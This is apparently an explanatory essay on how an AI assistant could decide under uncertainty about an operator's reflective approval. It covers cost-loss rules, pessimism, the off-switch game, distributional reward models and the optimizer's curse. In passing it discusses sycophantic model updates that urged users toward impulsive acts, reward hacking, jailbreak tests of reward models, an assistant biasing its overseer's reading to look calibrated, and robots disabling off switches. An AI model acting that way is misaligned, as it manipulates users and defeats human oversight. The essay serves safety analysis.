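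To test whether deliberation brings judgments together or drives them apart, researchers could randomly divide participants into many groups of 20 and have each group deliberate separately. If 60% of the population favors a proposal, the share in favor will initially vary between groups by chance, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The standard deviation should fall if deliberation brings judgments together. If deliberation drives them apart, the standard deviation might rise to 25 or 30 points, even though the members of each group now agree with one another more.

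### Is there a right way to reflect?

If different kinds of reflection lead the operator to different verdicts, the assistant has to know which kind counts. Many philosophers hold that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of her would value. On this view, her idealized verdict makes the answer right rather than being evidence of some further fact, so no outside standard can show which idealization gives the right answer.

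Giving her all the relevant facts may not settle which idealization to use. It would remove plain mistakes, such as believing that nobody could identify the patients when somebody could. But she could learn the same facts in different orders and form different attachments along the way. Nor do the facts determine how she should weigh one patient's privacy against another patient's cure. If she is torn between them now for reasons unrelated to the facts, she may still be torn when she knows everything.

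*If Anyone Builds It* gives an everyday example of how such attachments form. Someone drives to a grocery store only because she needs groceries. After a hundred trips she has grown fond of the route and would miss it if she moved to another city. She now values the route for its own sake, and she wouldn't have come to value it if the store had been on a different road.

Alternatively, the assistant could use whatever kind of reflection the operator prefers. But she may have conflicting preferences about that too. She might trust her judgment most after a quiet week alone, and also think that nobody should decide about patients without talking to one. Her preference could also be mistaken. If her preferred procedure led her to give up something she cares about deeply, she might reasonably conclude that the procedure was flawed.

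Asking which reflection procedure the overseer would choose after ideal reflection is circular, because someone must first decide what ideal reflection is. Requiring that she approve of the procedure after going through it doesn't help, because victims of successful brainwashing also approve of what was done to them.

A more cautious suggestion is for the operator to reflect in small steps, approving each one before she takes the next. This would protect her from sudden, alien changes of view, but it wouldn't guarantee a unique answer. Under the rule with two end points, the copy that starts at 0.495 reaches a firm no in 14 evenings, never moving more than a tenth of the scale in one evening. The copy that starts at 0.505 reaches a firm yes just as gradually, and both could sincerely approve of every step.

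Defenders of idealization can answer that these procedures may converge, or at least agree on enough to be useful. Hardly any reasonable procedure would lead the operator to publish her patients' names for fun, and an assistant can rely on that without knowing which procedure is best. This seems right, and it probably covers most of an assistant's daily work, but it doesn't cover the data set, where reasonable procedures might well disagree.

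Some people go further and say that an operator should bet on convergence anyway. If all good procedures lead to the same verdict, following one of them gives her the right answer. If they don't, she loses nothing, because no answer was better than any other. This is good advice for someone with no firm view, but an operator who is already sure that patients' privacy should come first could lose something, since following an arbitrary procedure might lead her to abandon that view.

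Where procedures lead to different verdicts, the operator could choose one procedure herself. She could ask the assistant in advance to predict the verdict she would give after spending a week with the file, then talking to the privacy lawyer, and then talking to a former patient. That would give the assistant a definite target, though on another day she might have put the lawyer last.

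## How could an AI act on a distribution of possible verdicts?

Suppose the operator has told the hospital's AI assistant exactly which week of reflection counts. The assistant's well-calibrated forecast is a 70% chance that she would endorse releasing the data set and a 30% chance that she would regret it. More computing won't make this forecast more certain, and the assistant still has to release the data set or hold it back.

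Say that a release she endorses is worth 1, a release she regrets costs *L*, and waiting is worth 0. The expected value of releasing is then

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × *L*,

which is positive only if *L* is below 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. If a regretted release is twice as bad as an endorsed one is good, releasing is worth 0.1 on average. If it is ten times as bad, releasing is worth −2.3, and the assistant should wait.

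### The cost-loss rule

People who use weather forecasts face the same kind of choice. A farmer can protect a crop from frost at a cost of *C*, or do nothing and lose *V* if frost comes. If the chance of frost is *p*, doing nothing costs *pV* on average, so protection is cheaper when *p* exceeds *C*/*V*, the cost-loss ratio. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the possible loss, which the user should take whenever the forecast probability exceeds 10%. NOAA's page *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* applies the rule to an ensemble of 14 forecasts. At the same ratio, a user should act as soon as two of the 14 show the bad weather.

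For the data set, waiting is the precaution. Compared with an endorsed release, waiting is always worse by 1 and a regretted release is worse by 1 + *L*. The assistant should therefore release only if the chance of regret is below 1/(1 + *L*), which is about 33% when *L* is 2 and 9% when *L* is 10.

The limit depends only on the stakes, so the operator can say how bad a mistake would be without knowing how likely it is. The assistant's developers can also improve its forecasts without knowing how much harm each mistake would do, because the forecasts depend only on the operator.

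The rule also shows how much a better forecast is worth. In *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, David Richardson of ECMWF measures this on a scale where 0 means doing no better than someone who knows only the base rate, and 1 means doing as well as someone who knows the future. Suppose the operator would endorse 70% of requests like this one, and the assistant can sort them, by reading them closely, into two equal groups, one with a 95% chance of approval and the other with 45%.

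| *L* | Chance of approval needed | Average value per request, base rate only | Average value, sorted requests | Richardson's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.10 | 0.425 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 91% | 0 | 0.225 | 0.32 |

Someone who knew every verdict in advance would get 0.7 per request in each row. Sorting the requests doesn't help when *L* is 0.5, because the assistant would release everything anyway, but it more than quadruples the average value when *L* is 2.

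Richardson adds that users with very large potential losses can gain a lot from ensembles of well over 50 members, while a standard overall score hardly improves beyond 30 to 50. If *L* is 49, for example, the assistant should release only when the chance of regret is below 2%. If the operator's real chance of regret is 4% and the assistant simulates her 50 times, there is still about a 13% chance that every simulation will come out as yes.

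### Four ways to decide

An assistant that follows the cost-loss rule maximizes expected approval, as Christiano's approval-directed agent does. Some philosophers recommend a similar rule, *maximizing expected choiceworthiness*, to people who are unsure which moral theory is right. The person scores each action under every theory, weights each score by how much they believe that theory, and chooses the action with the highest total. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) explores building this rule into AI systems.

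*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) objects that a theory with extreme enough scores can settle every decision, even if the agent hardly believes it. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the operator would later judge the release monstrous and score it at −10,000. The expected value is then about −9, even if she would score it at 1 in the other 999 cases. Christiano's scale from 0 to 1 prevents this, since a verdict with a probability of 0.001 can't lower the expected rating by more than 0.001. But if the operator spreads ordinary mistakes across most of the scale, she can't rate a real catastrophe much lower.

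The assistant could instead act only when the probability of approval meets a threshold, such as 90%. With a 70/30 split, it would wait, whatever the stakes. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a guardrail of this type, which rejects any action whose probability of causing harm is too high. An operator can set such a threshold and check that the assistant respects it without assigning a value to every outcome.

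However, a fixed 90% threshold gives the same decisions as the cost-loss rule with *L* fixed at 9. This threshold seems much too cautious for renaming a file and not cautious enough for publishing medical records. The operator could set different thresholds for different kinds of action, but she would still have to estimate the stakes of each kind.

A more pessimistic assistant would judge each action by the worst verdict it considers plausible. A verdict with a 30% chance is plausible, so this assistant would wait even if a regretted release did almost no harm. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen, 2020) describes a similar idealized agent, which considers a set of possible models of the world and follows the policy that does best under the worst of them. Cohen proved that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably never cause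 an event of an unprecedented kind. The agent can also hand decisions to a human mentor. It does this less and less over time, and eventually performs at least about as well as the mentor.

Bengio and colleagues explain the appeal of pessimism with an imaginary committee of wise people. Each member has a different theory that fits the evidence, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. Suppose nine of ten equally plausible members put the chance that the operator will regret the release at 1%, and the tenth puts it at 60%. The average is 6.9%, low enough to release when *L* is 10, but releasing would be a bad mistake if the tenth member is right. An assistant that uses the highest estimate can't underestimate the true risk, as long as one member is right.

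To stop far-fetched theories from blocking everything, Bengio and colleagues multiply each theory's estimate of the probability of harm by the theory's plausibility, then use the estimate from the theory with the highest product. They proved that with enough independent data from one source, this estimate will be at least as high as the true probability, provided the true theory is among those considered. A pessimistic assistant still needs a cutoff for unlikely verdicts. If it ignores verdicts with less than a 5% chance, it will accept an action with a 3% chance of a regret valued at −1,000, even though the action's expected value is about −29.

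Finally, the assistant could draw a verdict at random, with a 70% chance of yes, and follow it. In 100 such cases it would, on average, make 49 releases that the operator endorses and 21 that she regrets. It would also hold back 21 data sets she wanted released and 9 she didn't. Its decisions would match her verdicts 58 times, while an assistant that always released would match them 70 times.

The table shows the expected value of each rule for the 70/30 split.

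| Rule | *L* = 1 | *L* = 2 | *L* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize expected approval | Release, 0.4 | Release, 0.1 | Wait, 0 |
| Require a 90% chance of approval | Wait, 0 | Wait, 0 | Wait, 0 |
| Guard against the worst plausible verdict | Wait, 0 | Wait, 0 | Wait, 0 |
| Sample a verdict and follow it | 0.28 | 0.07 | −1.61 |

The expected value of sampling is a weighted average of the expected values of releasing and waiting, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. Sampling makes more sense when the distribution describes many people.

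Language models are also bad at sampling. In *Sample What You Say* (2026), Arabi, Smith and Yadav told a small model to flip a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time. The model gave heads a probability of 67.8%, even though such models can usually state the distribution they are meant to sample from. Larger models did no better in their tests. Training reduced that probability to 4.1%, still about eight times the target. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) also reports that training helps. For a yes-or-no verdict, an assistant could avoid the problem by using a random number generator.

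### What is it worth to ask first?

The assistant could also ask the operator, which none of these rules involves. Suppose it asks her today, before she has thought much about the release, and her answer matches her reflective verdict 85% of the time, whether that verdict would be yes or no. The assistant releases the data set if she says yes and waits if she says no.

There is a 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 chance that she says yes and would endorse the release, and a 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 chance that she says yes and would regret it. Asking is therefore worth

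0.595 − 0.045 × *L*,

before subtracting the cost of interrupting her.

| *L* | Release at once | Ask, then follow her answer | Most the assistant should pay to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.586 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.505 | 0.405 |
| 2.33 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 10 | −2.3 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| 20 | −5.3 | −0.305 | 0 |

The last column compares asking with the better of releasing and waiting. Asking is most valuable at *L* = 2.33, where releasing and waiting are equally good. It has no value if *L* is below about 0.4, because releasing is then better even after a no. It also has no value if *L* is above about 13, because waiting is then better even after a yes today, which raises the chance that she would endorse the release from 70% to 93%.

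*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same reasoning to explain when a robot would let a person turn it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Its goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it is unsure what they are. If the person always allows good actions and stops bad ones, the robot never does worse by proposing first. In the hospital example, a perfectly reliable answer would be worth the smaller of 0.7 and 0.3*L*, which is 0.6 when *L* is 2 and 0.7 when *L* is 10. If answers are right only 85% of the time, that value falls by about a third when *L* is 2 and by about four-fifths when *L* is 10.

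It matters a great deal which mistakes the operator makes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who errs mainly when little is at stake, and who allows an action worth *U* with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β)),

where β measures how unreliable she is. If β is 1, she allows a release worth 1 only 73% of the time, but allows one worth −10 only about once in 22,000 times. Her answers then match her reflective verdict about 81% of the time, less often than in the example above. Yet with *L* = 10, asking her is worth 0.51 instead of 0.145, because she almost never makes the expensive mistake.

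An operator who hasn't yet thought about a request may make the opposite mistake. She might approve the release today because she hasn't noticed that some patients have recognizable histories, which makes the release dangerous. The assistant can make her answer more reliable by pointing this out when it asks.

Some people's judgments aren't worth consulting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has a good estimate of what it should do and the toddler can't judge its driving.

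An assistant that treats a 70% chance of approval as certainty has no reason to ask its operator, because it expects her to say yes and would treat a no as her mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the person is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what she wants. A distribution over verdicts therefore helps the assistant decide whether to ask as well as whether to act. How often it can ask before the operator stops reading its requests carefully is a separate problem.

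### How AI models learn distributions of preference

An ordinary reward model gives each response one score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that a single score obscures the effects of "hidden context". This is anything that affects people's judgments but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who is judging, what standard they have in mind, or the day of the week.

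In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise high school students about college. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for poorer students. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of users lose 1 from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. Showing it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 on average, but users prefer the answer without it in four out of five comparisons, so the reward model learns to favor leaving it out. The researchers proved that ordinary preference learning ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. They also proved that no method can always recover average values from comparisons alone.

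The same problem affects an assistant that learns from one operator. If she sometimes reads requests with a particular patient in mind and sometimes doesn't, a record of her choices might show that she approves 70% of the time, but not how strongly she objects the other 30%. The assistant can therefore use comparisons to estimate the probability of a regretted release but not *L*, and the cost-loss rule requires both.

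Distributional preference learning replaces the single score with a range of scores. One version learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, so the chance that someone prefers response A to response B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version learns a probability for each of several fixed scores. In both, a wide range indicates that people's judgments depend on something the model can't see. More data of the same kind would not make the range shrink to a point.

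The researchers tested both versions on a public data set that mixes judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, without labels to distinguish the two. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in response to a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The cautious versions scored each response by the bottom 1% of its range, much as an assistant would if it guarded against the worst plausible verdict.

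| Model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Without the cautious rule, both versions that learned a distribution preferred harmful answers more often than the ordinary model did. An ordinary model trained only on judgments of harmlessness preferred harmful answers 3.7% of the time, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

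Later methods mostly change the form of the distribution or how the system uses it. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) learns a mean and a spread from cases where several people judged the same pair of responses. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) learns a full distribution over scores, which can have several peaks when people split into opposing camps. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains AI judges to predict how people's preferences divide. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces an agent's reward wherever human ratings vary, so the agent has less reason to pursue a high score that people disagree about.

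*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that turns random noise into scores, much as image generators turn noise into pictures. Running the network 32 times gives 32 possible scores for one response, and their distribution can take whatever shape fits the data. On standard tests, the network averaged 66.2%, about the same as an earlier model that learns only a mean and a spread (66.1%).

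The distribution was much more useful for deciding when to abstain than for ranking responses. On pairs of responses judged for helpfulness, the model chose the one people preferred 80.8% of the time. When it could skip the 30% of pairs it was least sure about, its accuracy on the rest rose to 88.1%, which implies that it was right on only about 64% of the pairs it skipped. A cautious rule that ranked every response by its mean score minus 0.4 standard deviations, with no skipping, improved accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points.

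An assistant with similar forecasts would probably gain more by referring doubtful requests to its operator than by handling them a little more cautiously itself. However, the 88.1% does not account for what it takes to handle the skipped cases.

### One person or many?

Most of these methods learn how people differ from each other. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 70% of the population would say yes to a question, the model says yes 70% of the time. This is the sampling rule, and it suits some tasks, such as testing a survey on simulated respondents before sending it to real ones. But someone has to choose the population, and the model will repeat harmful opinions as often as that population holds them. Randomness is also unwelcome where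 a system's behavior needs tight control.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) represents a population with several weighted reward models. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B. A single model that ranks A first treats everyone as if they preferred A, so its squared error is 0.3² = 0.09. A model that prefers A, weighted 0.7, and one that prefers B, weighted 0.3, together have no error. On four real data sets, two to four models were enough to match people's preferences better than any single ranking could. A chatbot could pick one of the models at random, in proportion to the weights, and give the answer that model prefers. On highly contested issues, though, the researchers think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

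Sampling lets a minority's view appear some of the time. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) applies a similar idea of fairness to moral theories. Each theory should have a say in proportion to how much the agent believes it, however extreme its scores are. The paper recommends voting to achieve this, but warns that random voting has serious problems. Fairness to a minority is no reason to sample one operator's verdicts, because if she has a 30% chance of saying no, the assistant leaves nobody out by acting on the more likely answer.

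Models are getting better at predicting how a population's opinions divide. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) learned a simple correction from two surveys and applied it to a third. In one test, this raised the average match with real opinion from 78.7 to 83.5 out of 100. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) has a model write out the perspectives of different kinds of people before predicting how opinion will divide. Its predictions were 8–26% closer to the real distributions than those of an earlier method that combines several language models.

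The same kind of training can help models predict individuals' answers. In *Spectrum Tuning* (2025), Sorensen, Newman and colleagues gave models some of a person's answers to a survey about values and asked them to predict the next one. The ordinary chat version of Google's Gemma 3 was right 40% of the time, and a version they had trained on a wide variety of human data was right 43% of the time. The chat version's stated probabilities were off by about 22 percentage points on average, but the retrained version's were off by less than one. They point out that an AI agent with well-calibrated forecasts could act alone when it is confident about what its user wants and ask when it isn't.

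These forecasts are still about answers a person gave once, so they don't show how one operator's verdicts vary from day to day or what she would say after more thought.

### When are the odds enough?

Knowing only the odds matters least when an assistant makes many similar decisions. Suppose each request it handles has a 70% chance of approval, with *L* = 2. Each release is worth 0.1 on average but has a 30% chance of going badly. Over 100 independent requests, the expected gain is 10, with about a 22% chance of an overall loss. Over 1,000, that chance falls to about 1%. The assistant still can't predict which releases the operator will regret, but this hardly affects the total.

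The calculation assumes that one regretted release doesn't make the next one worse. But two data sets that are harmless alone might identify a patient when someone combines them. Weather losses can compound similarly, as when a second storm hits a town that hasn't repaired its roofs. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* finds that estimates of a forecast's value depend heavily on assumptions about these compounding losses. The calculation also assumes that the assistant's forecasts fail independently, but a single misunderstanding of the operator could spoil hundreds of decisions at once.

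There also has to be some limit on how bad a mistake can be. If *L* is at most 10, a 91% chance of approval is enough. If *L* could be a million, the chance of disapproval would have to be below about one in a million. If nobody can put a limit on *L*, only certainty of approval is enough.

Being able to undo a mistake lowers *L*. Suppose publishing the data set would cause a loss of 10 if the operator regretted it. The assistant could instead give one trusted laboratory access through the hospital's own computers, and end that access if she objects. This might be worth only 0.6 if she endorses it, because fewer scientists benefit, but the loss might be only 0.5 if she doesn't. Its expected value is 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.27, which is better than publishing at once (−2.3), waiting (0), or asking today and publishing if she says yes (0.145). The assistant can work this out without a better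 forecast of her verdict.

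## When is a distribution of verdicts not enough?

The assistant could compare releasing, waiting and asking only because it trusted its forecast that the operator had a 70% chance of approving. But her odds of approving might change too unpredictably to forecast, nobody might be able to check the forecast, or the forecast might be wrong for every request at once. Even if the 70% is correct, it might not determine what she endorses.

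### Odds that change unpredictably

Forecasters can often predict the statistics of a simple chaotic system even when they can't predict the details. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* warns that this doesn't work for all chaotic systems. Some are non-stationary, meaning their statistics also change unpredictably over time. Others are multistable, meaning they can behave in quite different ways depending on how they start. Daza, Wagemakers and Sanjuán (2024) write in *Multistability and unpredictability* that multistability limits prediction in physical systems from tossed coins to black holes.

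Suppose the operator has two moods about privacy, each lasting weeks or months. She approves 90% of requests like the one for the data set when she is relaxed and 20% when she is worried. She spends half her time in each mood, so her long-run approval rate is 55%. An assistant that always forecasts 55% will be calibrated over several years. But if it handles 100 requests in one month, she will probably approve either about 90 or about 20 of them.

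The assistant can do much better by looking at her recent verdicts. A refusal is eight times as likely when she is worried as when she is relaxed, so if the assistant initially considers both moods equally likely, three refusals in a row make her 512 times as likely to be worried as relaxed. The assistant can also forecast how her chance of approving a request will change. If she is relaxed today and has a 10% chance of switching moods each week, her chance of approving is 83% a week from now, 59% after ten weeks and 55% after twenty. These forecasts also have a predictability horizon, but beyond it the assistant can still use the base rate.

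The objection is more serious if her moods don't switch at a steady rate, or if she enters a mood she has never been in before, perhaps because a patient has sued the hospital. The assistant then can't estimate the odds from her past verdicts. AI Impacts suggests that the distribution of a person's behavior could itself change chaotically, but makes no strong claim because this is hard to establish. It also mentions that people can predict each other partly because their brains work similarly. A colleague might therefore notice that the operator has become worried before the assistant has seen enough verdicts to tell.

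If the assistant can't find a single probability, it can use a range, as Aaronson suggested for human choices. Suppose it knows only that the chance of approval is between 20% and 90%. If the loss from a regretted release is *L* = 0.2, the assistant should release the data set, because release requires only a 17% chance of approval. If *L* is 10, it should wait, because release requires a 91% chance. The range doesn't determine the decision only when *L* is between 0.25 and 9.

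### Who checks the forecast?

An assistant could be badly calibrated for years about the verdicts an overseer would reach after idealized reflection, without anyone being able to tell from its record, because nobody can observe those verdicts. Weather forecasters, by contrast, soon find out whether it rains on 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain.

The operator's verdict after a real week's thought is a partial substitute. The assistant could write down its forecast, let her think for a week, and compare the forecast with her verdict. This takes a long time if a mistake would be serious, because the assistant then has to show that regret is rare. The table shows how many releases in a row she would have to endorse before the assistant could rule out an unacceptable chance of regret with 95% confidence, if the releases are independent and each has the same chance of regret.

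| *L* | Highest acceptable chance of regret | Endorsements needed in a row | Time at one per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 32 | 7 months |
| 49 | 2% | 149 | almost 3 years |
| 999 | 0.1% | 2,995 | 58 years |

Developers could save time by combining the records of many operators, but that would only test how well the assistant forecasts operators in general, and it might still be wrong about the particular operator it works for.

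Which requests the operator considers also matters. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) points out that nobody observes the results of decisions that were never made. If the assistant holds back a data set, the operator may never consider whether she would have endorsed its release. The assistant could avoid this gap by randomly choosing requests for her to review, including some it would have turned down.

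Unlike a rain forecast, a forecast of a verdict could affect the outcome. If the assistant also chooses what the operator reads during the week, it could push her toward the answer it predicted and look better calibrated than it is, so someone else should choose her reading during the test.

Passing a test on quick verdicts is weak evidence that a predictor can predict slower ones. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, such as the thumbs-up button, when it updated the model behind ChatGPT, and that it planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. An accurate forecast of which answers users would immediately like could still have missed the sycophancy.

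Verdicts after a day, a week and a month would be more informative together than separately. Suppose 20% of the operator's verdicts change between her first answer and the next day, 8% between then and the end of the week, and 3.2% between then and the end of the month. Each figure is 40% of the one before. If this pattern continued over ever longer periods, later changes would add up to only about another 2.1%, and her verdict after a month would be a good guide to any later one. If 20% changed in every period instead, her verdict after a month would be a poor guide to her verdict after a year.

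This extrapolation could fail because idealized reflection may involve knowledge and experiences that no one could gain in a month. Even ordinary changes over longer periods are uncertain. Keswani and colleagues followed people for at most two weeks, and they note that preferences might change more over a longer time. So tests can support a forecast of the operator's verdict next month, but they support a forecast of her idealized verdict only if we assume that the extra reflection works like the reflection already observed.

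### The same mistake a hundred times

Suppose the assistant takes 100 actions, each with a 90% chance of approval. On average, the operator will object to 10 of them. If the errors in the assistant's forecasts are independent, the standard deviation is 3, and the chance of more than 20 objections is less than one in a thousand. But all 100 forecasts might depend on one assumption, such as that the operator doesn't mind sharing data without names. If that assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 10% chance that she objects to all 100 actions, and otherwise she objects to none.

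Between these extremes, let ρ be the correlation between any two errors. The variance of the number of objections is then

100 × 0.9 × 0.1 × (1 + 99ρ).

| Correlation between errors | Average number of objections | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 21.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 |

The standard deviation more than triples with a correlation of only 0.1. The forecasts are calibrated on average in every row, so a calibration test that pools many unrelated situations wouldn't reveal the difference.

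The same reasoning applies when 100 hospitals use copies of one model. Each copy has its own operator, but if the model generally underestimates how much people worry about recognizable medical histories, all the copies will make that mistake. Consulting models from different companies may not prevent this, because different models often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random wrong answers would match a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for which company had made them. Some agreement is unsurprising, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others,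 and if a question's answer key is faulty, good models would be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

A vote among models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote gave no way to tell which. Weaker models probably lowered the vote's accuracy too, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

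Forecasts show a similar pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. This figure exaggerates how much the models have in common, because Spiro measured all three against the same outcomes. Two forecasters who always say 50% will have perfectly correlated errors, even if neither has made a mistake. The finding is still a reason to treat agreement between assistants from different companies as weak evidence that an operator would approve.

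None of these studies measured errors in predicting an overseer's verdicts. One advantage of a shared error is that a single case can reveal it. In the example where the operator objects to all 100 actions or to none, the assistant could take one action, wait for her verdict, and take the other 99 only if she doesn't object. The average number of objections would fall from 10 to 0.1. If the errors are independent, a trial like this reveals little about the other 99 actions, but objections to all 100 are very unlikely.

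The trial works only if the verdict comes before the other copies act. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update, released on April 25, 2025, that validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28. Because users shared one model, OpenAI could fix the problem for everyone at once, but a single update could also spread the problem widely within three days. If operators typically took a month to regret a release, the hospitals' assistants could release a great many data sets before anyone noticed.

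### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

The assistant could draft many plans, with different recipients, safeguards and omitted details, instead of only choosing between releasing the data set and waiting. If it then picks the plan with the highest predicted approval, it has probably overestimated that plan's approval, because overestimates make a plan more likely to be picked.

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes this effect with equally good options. If the estimation errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, the best-looking of three options is overestimated by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and the best-looking of 30 by about two. The bias comes from choosing the highest estimate, since each estimate is unbiased before the choice.

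The effect also occurs when some plans really are better. Suppose that the operator's ratings of possible plans average 50 points, with a standard deviation of 10, and that the assistant's predictions have independent errors with the same standard deviation. The predictions then have a standard deviation of about 14.1, and half of their variance is error. *The Winner’s Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula for the average overestimate of the winner, when no error is common to all the options:

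(1 − *h*²) × σ × κ.

Here *h*² is the share of the predictions' variance that reflects real differences, σ is the predictions' standard deviation, and κ is how many standard deviations the best of *N* typically lies above the mean. For 100 plans, κ is about 2.5, so the overestimate is 0.5 × 14.1 × 2.5, or about 18 points.

The last column of the table shows the case where one plan in a thousand is a trap, meaning a plan that the assistant rates above all ordinary plans but the operator would rate at 0. For example, a plan might remove every name but keep exact admission dates, which a newspaper reader could match to a famous accident.

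| Plans considered | Winner's predicted rating, no traps | Winner's real rating, no traps | Winner's real rating, with traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 72 | 61 | 60 |
| 30 | 79 | 64 | 63 |
| 100 | 85 | 68 | 61 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 27 |

Without traps, considering more plans still helps the operator, though less than the assistant expects. The assistant can correct its overestimate by moving each prediction halfway toward 50, since half of the variance is error. This turns the 96 into 73. The correction can change the decision when some predictions are more reliable than others. Suppose a familiar plan has a predicted rating of 70 with a typical error of 2, and an unusual one has a predicted rating of 80 with a typical error of 20. Bayes' rule lowers the familiar plan's rating to 69 and the unusual one's to 56.

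When some plans are traps, considering more plans helps at first and then hurts. The assistant has a 1% chance of finding a trap among 10 plans, but a 63% chance among 1,000. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows the same pattern in a small model with five possible outputs. As selection becomes stronger, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then falls toward 0.10.

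Moving every prediction toward the average leaves the traps at the top of the list. A calibration test on ordinary plans would hardly detect them, since only one plan in a thousand is a trap. Abram Demski makes a similar distinction in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), whose title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. Demski argues that calibration largely fixes ordinary overestimation, since a forecaster who has often been too optimistic can learn to correct for it, but that extreme cases remain a concern because the forecaster has rarely seen any. The *AISC team report* adds that the actions that look best are usually ones with little data about their true value.

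Bastani and colleagues found that overestimation can be large even when a model is accurate, stable and calibrated. They simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities, in which no assignment could do better than a random one. A standard method, which uses a predictive model both to choose the assignments and to estimate their benefit, gave an estimated increase in employment of about 60%. The model was calibrated on past assignments, but the program chose new ones that the model rated highly, and these were often overrated.

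How bad the problem gets depends on how the scoring errors are distributed. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that generates *N* answers and keeps the one with the highest score, where true quality has an upper limit. If the errors follow a bell curve and are independent of quality, increasing *N* keeps improving the result. If very large errors are more common (a heavy-tailed distribution), the quality of the chosen answer eventually falls back to average as *N* grows, because an extremely high score then reflects the error more than the answer's quality. It can even fall below average if the worst answers have the most variable scores.

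They also tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. The answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of which involved writing computer programs. In two of these, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs was about 17 percentage points worse than choosing one at random. So bad results among the top-scoring answers seem uncommon, at least when choosing among 32. But an assistant that compares thousands of plans relies on the top thousandth of its predictions, which these tests couldn't examine. If one answer in a thousand scored highly but was bad, only about 3% of sets of 32 would contain such an answer.

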